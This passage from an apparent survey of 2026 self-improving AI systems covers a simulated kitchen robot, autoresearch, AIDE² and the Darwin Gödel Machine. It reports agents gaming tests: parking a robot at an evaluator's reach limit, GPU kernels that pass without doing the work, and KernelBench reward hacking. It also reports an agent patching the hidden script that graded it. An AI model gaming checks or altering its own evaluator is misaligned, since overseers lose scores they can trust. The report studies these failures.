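The choice of score matters even when the measurement is real. Itoh and Kadomoto report that their processor does 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published open-source design they compare it with. But their processor runs at 130 megahertz and the older design runs at 155, so the older design does about 6% more work per second. It also uses less than half as many logic elements. The comparison is not exact, because the older design's published figures come from a faster grade of FPGA. Still, a loop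 that maximised work per cycle could easily favour a processor that is larger and slower overall.

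## A household robot: 123 rounds of accepted changes and no finished task

A loop can keep accepting changes without getting closer to its goal. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which coding agents spent several weeks improving the software of a robot in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The robot's main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, and to move anything already on that shelf to another one. Over 123 rounds, 57 of the agents' changes passed the acceptance tests, but the robot failed all 486 completed runs of the fridge task.

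### What the agents could change

The robot followed a *task program*, which split the fridge task into about 15 steps, such as finding the shelf, driving up to a bottle and grasping it. Each step called a *skill*, a piece of code that could call outside models, for example one that outlines objects in a camera image.

Three agents worked on this software, all running first on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. The first wrote the task programs. The second studied recorded failures, including pictures from the robot's cameras, and rewrote the skills. When it decided new code could not fix a failure, it could ask the third to find and install another outside model. While the robot worked, it had only its cameras, its joint sensors and the models its skills called, and could not consult GPT.

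Only people could change the test system, which consisted of the evaluators, the acceptance tests, the agents' records of earlier attempts and the description of the robot's motors, but they could not write skills, task programs or the code that connected outside models.

### How a change got accepted

An evaluator judged each step from the simulator's exact record of where everything was, which the robot could not see. It attached a short diagnosis to each failure, such as "wrong region" or "no grasp contact". The agent then proposed a repair, which had to pass a series of tests:

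1. The system replayed the recorded failure with the new code in place, to see whether the step now succeeded.
2. It ran the old and new code in pairs on fresh scenes and on a separate task that the agent never saw.
3. Later in the project, it also tried the repair on recorded failures that it had kept from the agent, and checked the other skills that the repair might affect.

The procedure included a held-out test and a check for side effects, and accepted changes went live in the next round. About one in 15 of the agents' 847 attempts led to an accepted change.

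### Early discovery, then a standstill

The run began well. The bottles started out of the robot's view, and nobody had told the agents. The robot confidently picked out similar objects that it could see, and the agent tried to improve how these were ranked. People then corrected the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target, and the agent changed its approach. It asked for a model that chooses new viewpoints, found that the planner treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, requested a repair, and wrote a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it could not see. Wang writes that this kind of failure then disappeared, but it came back later, and in the final round one run of another task failed because the target was out of view.

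From round 37 to round 102, most of the new problems concerned reaching and grasping, and they exposed faults in the test system. The evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm, in any direction. The agent's approach skill learned to park the robot almost exactly at that limit, with 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The arm could not grasp anything from there. Like the false speedups in GPU kernels, parking at the limit raised the score without completing the task, although Wang points out that the agent was only following the incorrect information it had. The description of the robot also omitted the torso lift, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf, and understated the speed of its base by a factor of 23.

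The team added two easier tasks, putting an item in a cabinet and putting one in the sink. The robot never succeeded at the cabinet task. It succeeded at the sink task in 14 of 230 runs, but in nine of those an intermediate step had failed. In most of the successes, the robot let go of the object in the wrong place and it happened to fall into the sink.

In the last 21 rounds, the results on the fridge task hardly varied. In three of the four scenes, the robot failed every time to find the top shelf, usually because it chose the shelf below, and in the fourth it failed at grasping. Between rounds 114 and 121, the agents installed 11 new models, several of them meant for the shelf problem, but the robot never used any of them. Installing a model did not make any skill call it, and no agent had the job of connecting models to skills.

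### Two human repairs for every accepted change

People made 113 repairs to the test system during the run, about two for each of the 57 accepted changes. Most repairs corrected the agents' instructions, records or scores, and few involved the simulator.

One fault was in how the system recorded attempts. In 88 cases, an agent requested a new model, and the system treated the request as a code change, found that it did not help the robot, and recorded it as a failed attempt. The agent later declined to work on the shelf problem 15 times because its request was already recorded. The wording of the instructions also mattered. After a warning that the tests reject repairs that fit only one scene, the agent declined nearly every problem for two rounds. When people rewrote one paragraph to explain that later attempts build on rejected ones, the agent wrote new code in 11 of 12 attempts.

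Some of these repairs were one-time work in building the system, so a longer run might need repairs less often. Wang lists no repairs for problems that arose in the last 11 rounds. But the agents got only one change accepted in those rounds, so repairing the test system was not enough to restart progress.

The agents had diagnosed several of the faults themselves, usually when explaining why they declined to change a skill. Wang therefore suggests letting agents propose changes to the test system, and replaying old decisions to see which ones each change would reverse. This loosens the rule that an agent must not change its own evaluator, and someone still has to judge whether the old or the new decision was right. It seems safer to let agents report faults and leave the decision to people, or to a measurement that the agents can't influence.

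### Three conditions for a useful change

Wang explains the standstill with three conditions that must hold before an accepted change can be expected to help with the whole task.

**The agent needs a correct description of the failure.** The best evidence is the search skill, where the agent made little progress until people corrected the diagnosis and then solved the problem. In grasping, when the arm stopped short of an object, the evaluator correctly recorded "no grasp contact", but this led the agent to improve the grasp when the fault was in the movement before it.

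**A fix must lie within what the agent may change.** According to Wang, the robot's problem with finding the top shelf did not meet this condition. The robot relied on two models to find regions in an image. SAM 3 could find shelves but not tell which was on top, and Florence-2 accepted a phrase specifying the top shelf but marked an area covering several shelves. The agent tried to compensate by adding geometric rules, until the skill had 3,056 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. It made 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, and every attempt fixed the same one and left the other unsolved. Wang calls this *semantic displacement*, because the agent was writing rules to replace an understanding that the models lacked.

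A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, could have helped. Qwen2.5-VL, a small model of this kind, found the right shelf in all four camera views that Wang tried. The GPT model behind the agent could probably have found the shelf too, since it received pictures of the failures, but it could influence the robot only through code.

This fix was less clearly out of the agents' reach. They could ask for new models, and 46 of the 88 misfiled requests concerned the shelf problem. But the agent kept asking for improvements to the kind of model it already had, and vision-language models entered the loop only after a person suggested them. The shelf problem may therefore have come as much from failures in the agents' records as from limits on what they could change.

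**The test must distinguish better changes from worse ones.** The replay test initially required a repair to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases. Most problems had only one or two cases, so a repair that fixed one of two scored 50% and failed. The tests rejected 119 repairs that had fixed at least one recorded case.

The tests were also too lenient. Between rounds 40 and 65, they accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost any comparison on fresh scenes. These changes, more than a third of the 57, had passed only on failures that the agent had already studied. Chance also affected the results. When the team reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new code had given different results, 16 of the differences did not reappear.

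Wang's claim that software meets all three conditions with almost no effort is too strong, since GPU kernel tests accepted programs that did no work, and the wrong simulator could favour the slower of two designs. But a software test can usually repeat the same case exactly, which is often impossible for a robot that touches objects, even in simulation.

### Why the later steps produced so little evidence

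A task with many steps also limits what the loop can learn. Let *p₁* be the chance that the first step succeeds, *p₂* the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on up to the last step, *m*. Then

```
chance of reaching step j   = p₁ × p₂ × … × pⱼ₋₁
chance of finishing         = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ
```

If each of the first five steps succeeds half the time, the robot reaches the sixth in about 3% of its runs (0.5⁵). Observing the sixth step 20 times would then take about 640 runs, and the robot made only 486 at the fridge. The robot did worse than this in the second half of the experiment, when 57% of the 224 fridge runs failed at the first step and only two runs passed the first five.

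The agents therefore had many failures to study from the early steps of the task and almost none from the later steps. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which every task needed first. Wang calls this *frontier lock*. It also affects the acceptance tests, because a better grasp can't outperform the old one if the robot never gets as far as grasping. In round 60, the robot failed to reach that step in five of the six fresh scenes meant to test a new grasp.

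Wang adds that repairing a late step helps little while the early steps keep failing, but the reverse is also true. Raising the success rate of any one step, early or late, from 50% to 90% makes the robot 1.8 times as likely to finish, provided the other steps stay the same. Late steps differ only in producing less evidence. In round 118, the agents improved the grasp, and the gain held up in repeated tests on new scenes, but none of the next 60 runs finished a task.

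One remedy for frontier lock is to start some tests in the middle of the task, with the simulator set up as if the earlier steps had succeeded. Wang recommends this but did not try it for that purpose.

### The limits of a single run

The team ran the experiment once, in one kitchen layout, with no comparison group. The agents' GPT model, the tasks and the tests all changed during the experiment, so we can use the records to identify possible reasons progress stopped, but not to measure how much each one mattered. The 486 fridge runs are also weaker evidence than they sound, because the team reused the same four scenes. For 13 rounds in a row, the fridge and cabinet runs ended in exactly the same way.

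Wang acknowledges these limits and proposes an experiment to test nearly every recommendation. He also says the run can't show whether a different agent would have finished the task, although he expects a stronger one would only have written the geometric rules faster.

### Robot systems that did improve

Other systems that made clear progress in 2026 help show what the Singapore robot lacked. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NVIDIA that writes and repairs robot programs. The agent receives a detailed record of every call a program makes to the robot's cameras, planner or gripper. In one task, a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but not get close to it. The record showed that the planner kept rejecting positions too near the table's edge, so the agent wrote a routine that tried other directions.

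Giving the agent the detailed record and letting it rerun repaired programs raised its average success on a set of short tasks from 14% to 62%, and adding evolutionary search raised it to 72%. The agent developed each program on 15 starting layouts, and the researchers tested it on 50 others. A repair enters ASPIRE's library of skills only after a second agent reproduces its success. With a library built from 90 simpler tasks, ASPIRE completed 31% of its runs on new, longer tasks without further debugging, compared with 4% for an earlier agent.

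Those figures come from Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-6 Astra and newer Claude models, ASPIRE reached 96% to 99% on the short tasks without evolutionary search, so a stronger model helps a lot when the rest of the loop works. The Singapore team also used GPT-6 Astra for its last 48 rounds but made no progress with the fridge. This supports Wang's view that the set-up was at fault, but the comparison is rough, because most of ASPIRE's tasks were much shorter and Wang ran Astra at low or medium reasoning effort.

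*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses real robots. For each task, agents first built an automatic success check, an automatic way to reset the scene and a set of safety limits, with people judging the results. People also supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures for the success check. The researchers then froze the check, the reset and the limits, and the agents could change only the code that trained or controlled the robot. One check used two cameras to confirm that a zip tie had gone through its own head, since a single view could be misleading.

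ENPIRE also avoids frontier lock. Its reset code can complete the easy early steps and leave the robot at the start of the hardest one, such as holding a pin above a hole, so every run produces evidence about that step. In ENPIRE's simulated kitchen tests, which used a newer version of RoboCasa, the robot's programs could also query a vision-language model, which the Singapore robot could not do for most of its run.

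Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries per run. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 40% of the time would reach 99% within nine tries. The researchers count retries because a useful robot should recover from its mistakes. All three coding agents they tested learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two of them failed with a real block.

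The number of test runs behind each decision matters too. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one agent improve the prompts, tools and rules of a second agent that operated a simulated robot arm. They ran the same 30-round loop with different numbers of test runs per round, then measured success on new tasks. The starting version scored 51% on those tasks.

| Test runs per round | Success on the loop's own tasks, start → end | Success on new tasks |
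|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% → 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% → 60% | 67% |

With five runs, one lucky result moves the score by 20 points. The loop that used five runs doubled its score on its own tasks but got slightly worse at new ones. Only the loop with 100 runs clearly improved. When Wei and colleagues accepted every change without comparing it to the previous version, success on the loop's own tasks fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds. They ran each setting only once, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the 16-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. The Singapore experiment used four scenes per task in each round.

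*RHO* (2026) describes a system that keeps the evaluator separate from the agent to prevent cheating. The system's programs succeeded in 45% of runs on altered versions of standard tasks, compared with 18% for an earlier agent.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 an agent called HexaShell led the public ranking for the newer RoboCasa benchmark with a score of 85.6. Kitchen tasks in general are therefore not beyond agents. High rankings should be read with some care, though, because the organisers of another robot benchmark found that the agent prompts in several leading entries contained fixed target positions and task-specific solutions.

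These systems show that robots can improve through feedback, but they are weaker evidence that the improver gets better. ENPIRE comes close to showing this, because its agents rewrite the code that trains the robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a fair test of such a system would compare whole experimental procedures, including the logs and code available to the agent, not just the robots they produce. Dong and colleagues found no robot study that ran a swap test between a changed improvement process and a frozen copy of the old one.

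## Automated machine-learning experiments, and an agent that rewrote the experimenter

Training a small language model gives an agent much clearer feedback than a robot does. A run can take minutes, a computer can repeat it under nearly identical conditions, and a single number measures the result. AI researchers already do a lot of this work by hand, changing a setting, training a small model and checking whether it learned better. In 2026, agents took over this process in several public projects, and the company Weco had one agent rewrite another agent that runs such experiments.

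### Five-minute experiments

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program that gives a coding agent a language model to improve. According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, the program has three main files. A person writes the agent's instructions in one, and the agent edits another, which contains the model's design and training code. The third contains the evaluator, which the agent must not modify.

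Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and then measures its *validation loss*, its error in predicting text it did not train on. Autoresearch expresses this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions. A model that always gave the correct next byte a 50% chance would score 1, and one that always gave it a 25% chance would score 2. The program keeps the change if the score falls and reverts it otherwise. One GPU runs about 12 experiments an hour, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

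Garry's List reproduces the record of a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. The agent halved the amount of text processed in each training step, so more steps fitted into five minutes. It also raised some learning rates, which set how far each step adjusts the model, and shortened the stretch of earlier text that many of the model's layers could use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's theorem implies that a loop testing 83 useless changes would keep about four by luck. Most of the 15 were therefore probably real improvements, at least for five-minute training runs.

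Karpathy's best-known run lasted two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. It found them on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them all to a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Testing the changes on the larger model matters because a setting that helps a small model in a short run can easily fail in a longer one. An 11% saving spread evenly over 20 changes is about 0.6% per change, which is hard to tell from noise in a single experiment. Some of the changes may therefore do nothing, even though the combined saving is real.

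Karpathy's loop improved the training script but left the agent unchanged. The agent could use its earlier results within the project, but it would start a new project with the same model and harness. The newly trained model could not replace the agent's own model, because a model at GPT-2's level is far too weak to do this work. The loop would improve the agent only if a company used the same changes to train the agent's next model and, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel, the somewhat cheaper training run led to a noticeably better research agent.

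### Ten thousand runs

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop on a larger scale in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. It chose the part of the contest in which contestants try to reach a set validation loss in the fewest training steps. They may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model after each step), its schedules, the model's starting values and a few other settings.

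Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the standard method needed 3,500 training steps and that the best public record was 3,225 when the agents began. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, while the human record had fallen to 2,990.

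The agents finished 2% ahead of the best human result, but may have needed people's help to do so. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, an automated summary, describes them as good at tuning and recombining methods but dependent on new human records to keep improving. The score is also an imperfect proxy for training time, because a change that cuts the number of steps but makes each one slower might save no time.

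METR (2026) proposes comparing agents with people by *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, the labour to go from 3,225 steps to 2,930 would cost about $24,000. If an H200 rents for $2 an hour, the agents' computing would cost about $28,000, plus the charge for using the models. These estimates are too rough to show which was cheaper, especially since METR's $2,500 leaves out the computing that people use, but they suggest that the agents had no large cost advantage in May 2026.

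Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting eight days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result as 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After the first 24 hours, Fable 5 was only down to 3,010 steps, so the extra time helped a lot.

The harness may matter too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in one harness and 2,974 in another, though that gap could be chance. Because an agent's harness is code, an agent can try to improve it just as it would a training script.

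### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco tried this with AIDE², which it announced in July 2026 and described in more detail in September. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, explain that AIDE² consists of two loops, one inside the other. An inner agent tries to improve a piece of code, much as in autoresearch. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's harness and checks whether it has become better at this work:

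```
repeat 99 times:
    new_agent = outer_agent.rewrite(best_agent, earlier_grades)
    for each task:
        new_agent tries solutions, guided by a visible score,
            until the task's budget runs out
        new_agent hands in one solution
        the evaluator grades it on hidden data
    if new_agent has the highest average grade so far:
        best_agent = new_agent
```

The tasks covered training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for programming-contest problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier agent that rewrites its own code, selects versions by their coding scores, whereas AIDE² selects them by their skill at AI research.

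Every version of the inner agent got the same dollar budget for a given task, to cover both language model use and running its solutions, so a rewrite could not do better just by spending more. The inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a small, cheap model that did as well as more expensive ones on these budgets. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, because writing a new version cost much less than testing it.

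The inner agent started as a simplified version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent. The outer agent was the company's production version, which its engineers had tuned for two years. The run improved the inner agent but did not change the outer agent, which is the improver in this report's terms. Srikanth and colleagues still call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits.

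The run took eight days and produced 100 agents, including the original. Seven of the 99 rewrites were improvements, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. AIDE² rejected the other 92, some of which did not run. The best agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-tuned agent's 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Under Chen, Zhu and Zheng's theorem, 99 useless proposals would produce 4.2 acceptances on average, or slightly fewer if some crashed. Weco's main run had seven, and two further runs had two and four, an average of 4.3. The size of the gain is stronger evidence. Luck alone would be expected to raise the best grade by 0.075 only if single grades had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and Weco treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. But because useless rewrites can be accepted by luck, the agents still needed testing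 on other tasks.

### How hidden scores penalise cheating

While the inner agent works, it sees only the visible score. AIDE² decides whether to keep that agent by testing its finished solutions on different data. Suppose version A of the agent tunes its solutions closely to the visible tests and version B does not:

| Inner agent | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
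| B | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A loop that selected by visible score would keep A, and later rewrites would build on its habits, but AIDE² keeps B. A trick that raises only the visible score gains an agent nothing and uses up money it could have spent on a better solution. Selecting this way affected many decisions, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher visible score than the best agent at the time.

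Hiding the score doesn't protect against a fault that the hidden tests share with the visible ones. In the GPU tests, for example, a kernel written for one array size would pass any number of hidden inputs of that size. The scores are also hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent sees them after every attempt and uses them to guide its changes, so over 99 rounds it can gradually fit the harness to the selection tasks.

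Weco's separation also had a gap. The hidden scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent contains a patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the inner agent's code could affect the program that graded it, which a fixed evaluator should prevent. Fewer crashes could also have raised the agent's grade without improving its research.

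Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, described a case in which a strict programming interface cut reward hacking to zero.

### What the final agent does differently

The starting agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from one early idea. The final agent uses five general strategies, such as an aggressive rewrite or a simple, robust solution. It divides its steps among them with a *bandit* rule, a standard method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. The best-known version, which the final agent uses for 70% of its steps, gives each strategy a priority:

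```
priority = average score + √(2 × ln(total steps) / steps spent on this strategy)
```

After 40 steps, a strategy with an average of 0.70 over 25 tries has a priority of 0.70 + 0.54 = 1.24. One with an average of 0.60 over only five tries has a priority of 0.60 + 1.21 = 1.81, so the agent tries it next. Every fifth step, the agent also continues its best solution so far under a different strategy, so it can leave a stalled line of work without losing a good solution.

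The other large change was to the prompts. The starting agent sent the language model the full history of its attempts with every call, so each cost more than the last. The final agent sends a short summary and adds recent error messages only if at least 15% of its attempts have been failing. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

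AIDE² also rejected ideas that work well elsewhere. A version with separate islands of programs, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, scored 0.021 below the best agent at the time. Islands may need far more attempts than these budgets allowed, since FunSearch used on the order of a million samples.

The final agent is harder to understand than one that people wrote. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which of its parts matter and which are leftovers. One part lowers the score of any solution far from the typical good one, to avoid picking a lucky result. Weco replayed the held-out runs and found that this rule had never changed the agent's choice.

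### Comparison with two years of human tuning

Weco's July report covered three held-out benchmarks, and the September paper added a fourth, FML-Bench. None of them influenced the run. ALE-Bench contains programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains machine-learning research problems. In WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather forecast, a kind of task not used for selection. Higher is better in every column, and the ranges are one standard error.

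| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-tuned | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the gains were real. It had a clear lead over the human-tuned agent only on ALE-Bench. Its lead on MLE-Bench was about one standard error, and the two agents essentially tied on FML-Bench. The weather result looks large, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement to the forecast in all three runs, while the starting and human-tuned agents each found something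 comparable at most once.

The contrast between eight days and two years also makes AIDE² look better than it should. Weco's engineers were building a product that has to work with existing features and infrastructure, rather than spending two years on these benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, their agent did no better than the simplified version that AIDE² started from. Their agent, running on Opus 4.7, also wrote all the rewrites.

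The final harness also helped other models. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, more than Claude Fable 5's 1,796 in the starting one. But Fable 5 scored about the same in both harnesses on MLE-Bench, so a strong model may gain little from a better harness on some tasks.

### Less reward hacking on kernels

Weco also checked whether the agents had become more likely to exploit a test. It used tasks from KernelBench, which times each GPU kernel on its own. An agent wrote a kernel to score well on KernelBench. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trained a neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

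In the September figures, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-tuned one. Weco's July figures, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), were higher but followed the same pattern, with 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final agent and 42% for the human-tuned one.

The test had 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the September rates correspond to 21 cases for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-tuned one. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the three-case difference between the final and human-tuned agents could easily be chance. The definition also counts honest failures, such as a kernel that is fast for the test's array size but slow for the sizes used in training. An agent that found fewer speedups of any kind would get a lower rate, because only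 kernels that look faster can count.

Selection by hidden scores plausibly caused the improvement, since it favoured agents whose solutions worked on new data. A simpler possible explanation is that the final agent adds a reminder to every request for code that data it cannot see will determine its score, and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. Srikanth and colleagues say their results do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. Repeating the test without the reminder would help show whether the reminder was responsible.

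### Whether harness gains carry over to new tasks

Many developers now let agents edit a harness until its benchmark score rises. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 improving a harness for Kimi K3. The agent raised the harness's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. A gain like this is most useful if it also appears on tasks that did not guide the edits.

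With RRSI, the method for limiting over-fitting described at the start of this report, gains on the tasks that guided the edits can be much larger than gains on other tasks. The largest gain on the guiding tasks was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The largest gain on other tasks, 4.7 points, came from a separate experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 did legal work, so the two maximums come from different harnesses.

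The legal experiment is more informative because Xia and colleagues, who developed RRSI, also ran it without RRSI's safeguards. The table gives average scores and the number of tokens the model processed per attempt.

| Harness | Legal tasks that guided the edits | Other legal tasks | Three other office benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
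| Evolved without safeguards | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Without safeguards, the harness gained 3.4 points on the tasks that guided the edits but only 0.6 on the other office benchmarks, and it used more than twice as many tokens. With RRSI, it gained only 1.1 points on the first set but 3.9 on the other benchmarks. A developer who compared the two versions only on the tasks that guided the edits would have picked the one that gained less on the other benchmarks.

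RRSI's safeguards act at two points. Before a test, the proposing agent may combine several edits early in a run but fewer later on, which makes it easier to see which edit helped. A critic, also a language model, rejects any edit that contains answers, names or values from the benchmark. After a test, RRSI ignores apparent gains that are within the noise of repeated runs, and it accepts a more expensive harness only if

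```
increase in token cost ≤ basic allowance + (allowance per point × points gained)
```

If the basic allowance were 5%, with another 5% for each point of improvement, a harness that was 3 points better could use up to 20% more tokens. The proposing agent also receives a list of parts that have not helped recently, so it can delete them. Scores on the other benchmarks fell by 1.7 points when the team removed the limits on proposals, and by 2.6 points when it removed the tests for acceptance. RRSI's harness still used 55% more tokens than the original, so extra computing may account for part of its gain. AIDE² avoids this problem by giving every agent the same budget.

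*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) compares these rules to *regularisation*, the standard techniques that stop a neural network from memorising its training data. It also describes SkillEvoReg, a method that hides random parts of an agent's written instructions during a task, then uses the result to revise the instructions.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested how well different models improve a harness. An agent could see detailed results on one set of tasks and the average score on a second, but nothing about the third, which decided its final score. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

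```
gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)
```

In 115 of the 162 runs that used the second set, the final score was lower than the best score on that set. Some of this drop is probably because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, although Ursekar and colleagues note that the final tasks may have been harder. On three of the four benchmarks, every improved harness lost part of its gain when it ran with a different model.

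One run shows how such gains can arise. Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness that answers questions about a collection of documents. It made some general repairs, such as preventing premature answers, but also added a cheat sheet about tables in those documents, which is unlikely to help with other collections. Its last three changes each added one parallel attempt per question, raising the number from three to six. More attempts can produce better answers, but each one costs money.

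Gains were much smaller when the starting harness was already good. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the average gain was 0.31 from a harness that did not work at all, 0.16 from one that scored 0.475 and only 0.02 from one that scored 0.596. These figures already allow for the smaller room for improvement. The final scores can also be compared with those of harnesses that developers could simply download:

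| Benchmark | Starting harness | Best result from an agent's edits | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Research in a fixed library | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| General assistant tasks | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The agents' results are three-run averages for the best of 15 combinations of model and coding tool, so they look somewhat better than a typical run. Even so, they beat the best ready-made harness on only two of the four benchmarks. AIDE² started from a deliberately simplified agent, so its early improvements may have been easier to find than improvements to the human-tuned agent would have been.

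### The ignition test

Weco ranks self-improving systems by level. It defines Level 1, "Net Positive", as a system that improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand (quoted by iCompaas), and claims this level for AIDE². The held-out results make the claim reasonable, although the comparison with two years of human work is loose. Level 2, "Ignition", also requires a newer version of the system to be better than its predecessor at producing improvements on the same budget. Weco does not claim to have reached Level 2, and says the current system is not near an intelligence explosion (quoted by Noqta).

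Weco tested for ignition with a version of the swap test. The researchers used the agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-tuned agent as the outer agent in three other runs. All six runs started with the same inner agent.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-tuned one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent, which might mean it works faster. With only three runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, but they conclude that the evolved agent was not obviously worse.

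There may also have been too little left to improve. The original run had ended at 0.778, almost the same grade as both sides of the ignition test. If the selection tasks allow little progress beyond that point, a better improver could have shown its advantage only by getting there sooner. A weaker starting inner agent or harder tasks would give a better test.

A stronger test would also compare the final inner agents on held-out benchmarks, because the grades in the ignition test come from the same tasks used to select the agents. Showing that the gains compound would take several such tests in a row. The 300 steps of the ignition test alone represent 24 days of running time at the main run's pace of about 12 agents a day. Srikanth and colleagues thought the extra runs and held-out tests needed for a firm answer would be too expensive.

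## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In the main AIDE² run, one agent rewrote another and never changed itself. A coding agent could in principle rewrite itself, because its harness is code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each agent writes its successor. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite will help before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the rewrite and then tests it. As in Darwinian evolution, it keeps a varied population rather than a single best design.

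### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with one simple agent, built on a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment). It has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's odds, and each working child it already has lowers them.
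2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The best versions attempt 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

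The odds in the first step are proportional to

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + working children)
```

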